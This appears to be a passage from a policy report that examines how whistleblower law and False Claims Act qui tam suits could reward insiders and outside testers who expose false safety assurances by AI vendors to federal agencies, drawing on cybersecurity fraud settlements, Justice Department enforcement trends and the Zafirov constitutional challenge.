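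The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at public companies, but officials at first read it narrowly. They dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

Unpaid red-teamers and academics, whose accounts an operator can close, are in an even weaker position. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the SEC has paid outsiders for years, while the AI bills don't even protect outsiders.

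Employees may also lack protection. Not every state protects what Ganz and Koch call "duty speech", so someone whose job is to find faults may have to argue that a report was more than ordinary work. An engineer on a work visa who lost their job could also lose the right to stay in the country. The federal bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to show that it also posed a substantial and specific danger, or rely on California's protections.

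## Qui tam suits over false safety claims

An employee who reports to the SEC depends on the agency to take up the case, but in a qui tam suit the employee can go to court and continue even if the government declines to help. The False Claims Act, which allows these suits, dates from the Civil War, when contractors were cheating the army. Congress strengthened it in 1986, and settlements and judgments since then exceed $85 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

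### How a suit proceeds

1. The relator files a complaint in federal court under seal and gives the Department of Justice the evidence. The company doesn't learn of the suit at this stage. Only the first person to sue over a given fraud can collect.
2. The government investigates. The law gives it 60 days, but judges often grant extensions, and an investigation can take years.
3. The government decides whether to join. If it does, it takes control of the case. If it declines, the relator may go on alone without taking direction from the government, as Schwabe's *Key Compliance Lessons from the DOJ's 2025 False Claims Act Actions* explains. The government can also ask the court to dismiss the suit.
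4. The court lifts the seal, and the two sides settle or go to trial.
5. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator receives 15–25% of the recovery if the government joined and 25–30% if it didn't.

The losing company also pays the relator's legal costs, which can exceed the damages. In a case about services at American bases in Afghanistan, the relators continued without the government and won $15 million from a jury in March 2026, which tripling raises to $45 million. They then asked for more than $96 million in fees and costs, according to Husch Blackwell's *2026 Mid-Year FCA Update* (2026).

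A company that wants to pay a relator to stay silent has to do so before the relator files suit. Paying afterward is difficult because the relator can't drop the suit without the written consent of the court and the Attorney General.

### What a relator would have to prove about a filter

Suppose a vendor sells a federal agency an AI programming assistant for $4 million. The vendor promises in its proposal that a filter blocks at least 99% of plainly worded requests for malware. An engineer at the vendor discovers that nobody connected the filter to the agency's version. To win a qui tam suit, the engineer has to prove that there was a claim for payment, that it was false, that the vendor knew it was false, and that the falsehood was material.

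The vendor's invoices are claims for payment, but the false statement can appear elsewhere in its dealings with the agency. K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026) warns contractors about statements in proposals, questionnaires and compliance reports.

The promised 99% is specific enough for the engineer to disprove. But if the filter worked when the vendor signed the contract and an update disconnected it ten months later, the proposal was true. The engineer would then argue that the later invoices were misleading because the vendor billed for a protected assistant without disclosing that the protection was off. The Supreme Court accepted this type of argument in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), where the claims for payment included specific statements about what the company had provided.

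A vendor acts knowingly if it knows the truth, deliberately avoids learning it, or recklessly disregards it. An honest mistake is not enough. An unanswered email about the missing filter would be good evidence that the vendor acted knowingly, as would a bug bounty report it had accepted before sending the next invoice. An outside finder's work could therefore help an insider's lawsuit.

A falsehood is material if it would naturally tend to influence the decision to pay. Under *Escobar*, if an agency knows of a failure and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the failure wasn't material. This would probably be the vendor's best defence in a case about jailbreaks, since buyers know that people can break filters. The defence would be much weaker if the filter was never on. An agency can help a future relator by writing the failure rate into the contract as a condition of payment.

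These last two requirements give the vendor a reason to disclose failures. If it promptly tells the agency that the filter is off, and the agency pays anyway, the relator will struggle to prove that later invoices were fraudulent.

### What the $4 million contract could yield

The recovery depends mainly on how much the agency lost. The table compares two cases, one where the assistant is worthless to the agency without the filter and one where the filter accounts for $500,000 of the price.

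| | Assistant worthless without the filter | Filter worth $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $4 million | $500,000 |
| Tripled | $12 million | $1.5 million |
| Relator's share if the government joins | $1.8–3 million | $225,000–375,000 |
| Relator's share if it declines | $3–3.6 million | $375,000–450,000 |

Penalties are added to the damages. In 2025 they ranged from about $14,000 to $28,600 per false claim, so 48 monthly invoices would add roughly $0.7–1.4 million. The vendor will argue for the smaller loss, since the agency's programmers used the assistant every day. Settlements may also fall below triple damages, because the government gives credit to companies that disclose misconduct or cooperate.

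According to the Department of Justice's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026), the government has recently pursued and recovered money in about 22% of all qui tam suits. At that rate, and with a 20% share, the engineer in the earlier example could expect about $528,000 from a suit if the whole contract counts as lost, and $66,000 if only the filter does, before penalties. That engineer expected to lose $557,000 by reporting. An insider with documents probably has better odds than the average relator, but the smaller case still doesn't look worth the expected loss.

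The Act itself can reduce the expected loss, because it entitles employees, contractors and agents who suffer retaliation to double back pay and other remedies. It may therefore protect some outside testers whom Grassley's AI bill might miss.

Damages depend more on the size of the contract than on the danger. A vendor that lets an agency try its model for $1 would owe $3 in tripled damages, however dangerous it was to leave out the filter, so only the penalties would make such a suit worth filing.

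### False assurances about cybersecurity

The closest tested parallel is suits over computer security. Since 2021, the Department of Justice has used the False Claims Act against contractors that misstate how well they protect their systems. As with an AI filter, the buyer can't easily inspect the protection, and the contractor's claims about it can be false for years before anything goes wrong.

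#### Illumina

Illumina, which makes machines that read genetic sequences, sold them to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023. The government alleged that the machines' software was vulnerable, that Illumina lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing the weaknesses, and that it had falsely said the software met standards of the International Organization for Standardization and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

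Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who managed products already on the market, sued the company in 2023. Illumina paid $9.8 million in 2025, and Lenore received $1.9 million, or about 19%, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

#### Georgia Tech

The Georgia Tech case concerned a lab that did sensitive cyber-defence research for the military. The government alleged that the lab had not installed, updated or run antivirus tools until December 2021. It also alleged that the university and its research corporation had given the Defense Department a false security score of 98 out of 110. The score supposedly covered the whole campus, but the campus had no single computer system, and the score was based on a "fictitious" one.

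Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, former senior members of the university's cybersecurity compliance team, brought the suit. The research corporation paid $875,000 in September 2025, and the two shared 23% of it, or $201,250, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*.

#### Whether anyone has to suffer harm

Neither announcement alleges that an intruder broke in. Brenna Jenny, who oversees the Department's False Claims Act cases, has said its cyber cases are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations", according to JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, who defend companies, agree that a false certification is enough to bring a case.

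Harm can still affect how much a defendant pays. Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025) suggests that the lack of a breach may have made the government's losses harder to prove and so lowered Georgia Tech's payment. An AI vendor could make the same argument about a missing filter that nobody had exploited.

Both cases settled without a finding of liability. They show that companies will pay to end such suits, but not how a court would judge a similar assurance about AI.

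#### A score that an auditor can check

Cyber cases remain a small part of enforcement under the Act. Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) counts nine settlements worth $52 million in fiscal 2025, less than 1% of the total recovered. Smoak's *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (2026) describes the largest of the recent settlements, reached in November 2026 in a case that a whistleblower had started. The two aerospace companies agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA.

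Another contractor, LOGZONE, paid $507,144 after an audit found a security score that differed by 280 points from the one it had claimed, according to the National Law Review. A relator in such a case can cite a public checklist and a score that an auditor can recalculate. AI safeguards have no such official score, and a filter's measured failure rate depends on the test used. If the contract doesn't specify a test, the vendor can choose one that makes its assurance true.

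### Suits over AI systems

No qui tam suit over an AI model's safety or performance appears to have become public, although one could be under seal. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) describes how such a suit might arise, for example if a contractor overstates a model's accuracy, conceals its bias or neglects its security. The potential value of federal AI contracts (what they could eventually pay, not what agencies spent) rose from about $356 million in fiscal 2022 to $4.6 billion in 2023, so relators will probably have more to sue over.

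POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* describes a sales pitch that might attract a qui tam suit. Retired generals and defence officials had helped Rhombus sell its AI tools to the military, and the watchdog group concluded from records that the pitch "didn't always match reality". This alone doesn't amount to fraud. A relator would still need to show that the company gave a specific false assurance, that it knew the assurance was false, and that a payment depended on it.

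### Relators who mine public data

The Department of Justice reported more than $6.8 billion in False Claims Act settlements and judgments for fiscal 2025, the highest annual total in the Act's history. Qui tam matters accounted for $5.3 billion of that total and health care matters for $5.7 billion, with some matters counted in both figures.

Some of this money may never be paid. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen, which has appealed. Without that judgment, the total would have fallen short of the previous record of $6.1 billion, which Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review* dates to 2014.

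The number of new qui tam suits rose by almost a third in a year, from 980 to 1,297. More than 780 further suits followed by about April 2026, a pace of over 1,300 a year. Much of the growth comes from data miners, which are companies or individuals that search public records for signs of fraud without an inside source. They have filed more than 45% of all qui tam suits since fiscal 2024.

Many of the people who file these suits now use AI, which makes weak lawsuits easier to write, just as it does with bounty reports. Scott Marrah, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) that what would once have been a paragraph now fills 10 to 20 pages with citations. Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor, thinks the government is "getting overwhelmed". Both work at firms that defend companies, but the Justice Department's own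 figures support what they say about the volume of suits.

Data miners have been especially active on pandemic loans, because the government published lists of borrowers. The Department counts about 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic relief for small businesses, worth more than $850 million, and started more than three quarters of those cases itself. It thinks this suggests a lower success rate for relators. That may be true, but the figures cover only successful cases, and calculating a success rate also requires the number of unsuccessful cases each side brought.

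#### What counts as already public

The Act's public disclosure bar is a rule against suits that merely repeat public information. A court must generally dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, in a federal report or audit, or in a federal hearing in which the government took part. The suit can survive if the government opposes dismissal or if the relator is an "original source", meaning someone who told the government before the disclosure or whose independent knowledge materially adds to it.

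*Artificial Intelligence, the False Claims Act, and the Public Disclosure Bar* notes that relators who use AI on public data raise difficult questions under this rule. The rule could also stop watchdog groups from suing over AI safety claims. Some courts treat ordinary public websites as news media, so a system card on a company's website might count as a public disclosure. If the Midas Project had found that OpenAI misled a federal customer, and had relied only on two documents from OpenAI's website, OpenAI could have argued that the information was already public.

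The watchdog might have an answer. In *Silbersher v. Valeant* (2023), a federal appeals court let a patent lawyer's suit proceed because the scattered public documents revealed the alleged fraud only when combined. A finder who had run new tests on the model would probably be in an even stronger position, because the results would add unpublished information. But the finder would also have to show that the agency used the same version and that the vendor knew of the failure, which usually takes an insider.

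#### The Justice Department's response

In April 2026 the Department started FOCUS, an initiative that invites data miners to voluntary meetings with its fraud lawyers to explain their methods. It gives priority to those who understand the relevant programme's rules, check for innocent explanations, and can show both that a claim was false and that the company knew. The initiative works somewhat like a bounty platform's reputation system, except that newcomers can earn attention with a good method before winning anything.

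The Department has also revised its manual for prosecutors to encourage them to dismiss more suits, including some they had previously left to the relator. Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the change before leaving the government, expects prosecutors to use their power to dismiss "more aggressively", according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). Defendants may now petition the government to end a case.

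This should remove some worthless suits, but it also weakens one of the main attractions of qui tam: a relator can proceed when officials would rather not. An agency that depends on an AI vendor, or that approved the vendor's filter without testing it, might welcome a dismissal, and the vendor would have good reason to ask for one.

### Success and deterrence

In *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013), Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom studied how the Department screens suits. Roughly nine in ten of the suits the government joined produced a recovery, and about one in ten of those it declined did. Government lawyers bring money and investigative powers, but they also choose the strongest cases, so joining doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, a relator whose case the government declines will probably lose.

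The best evidence that the suits prevent fraud comes from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis compared spending on types of care that whistleblowers had challenged with spending on similar care they had not challenged. Suits that settled for a total of $1.9 billion saved Medicare about $19 billion by deterring further fraud. The government spent less than $110 million handling all the whistleblower suits filed in 2018.

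These estimates cover a few successful suits, so the average suit probably saves much less. Medicare also keeps detailed records of what it pays for, so a researcher could see spending fall after a suit. Agencies keep no comparable record of how often an AI vendor's filter fails, so it would be hard to tell whether a suit had led other vendors to repair their filters or to write vaguer proposals.

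### Private customers and sealed cases

The Act protects only government money. If a vendor makes the same false assurance to an agency, a hospital and a million private subscribers, the damages cover only what the agency lost. Some states have similar laws that protect their own money. *Into the AI Future* describes a professional relator who used AI in a suit against the landlord Invitation Homes under California's law. None of these laws pays a finder for showing that a vendor misled private customers.

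A more serious problem for safety is that the seal, which lets the government investigate before the company can hide evidence, also keeps users from learning that a safeguard may not work. The Georgia Tech relators sued in 2022, the government joined in August 2024, and the case settled in September 2025. Illumina settled about two years after Lenore sued.

An AI operator may replace a model several times in two years. By the time the court lifts the seal, it may be impossible to rerun the version that failed, so the relator needs to lawfully preserve evidence of what that version did. An engineer who wants the filter reconnected this week should tell the vendor's staff. But the vendor may then start preparing its defence, and a colleague who hears of the problem may file first.

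### The constitutional challenge

In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, ruled in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that the qui tam provisions were unconstitutional. She reasoned that a relator exercises the power of a federal officer without the appointment that the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, unanimously overturned the ruling on 1 September 2026. It held that relators are not officers, as several other appeals courts had held more than 20 years earlier, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). The appeals court sent two other arguments back to the Florida court. One is that the suits give private people executive power that belongs to the president. The other is that they interfere with the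 president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

Holland & Knight (2026) expects qui tam suits to continue as before in the meantime. The defendants had until 16 October to ask the appeals court for a rehearing and until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court.

In a 2023 dissent, Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider them, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). Two other appeals raise the same challenge, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. One is Janssen's appeal against the $1.6 billion judgment. The judges heard it in March 2026 and later sent the parties to mediation, so a settlement could end that case without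 a ruling.

If the Supreme Court struck down the qui tam provisions, the government could still sue contractors under the rest of the Act. Employees could still send the government information, but if it declined to act, they could no longer take a company to court themselves, as the relators in the Janssen case did.
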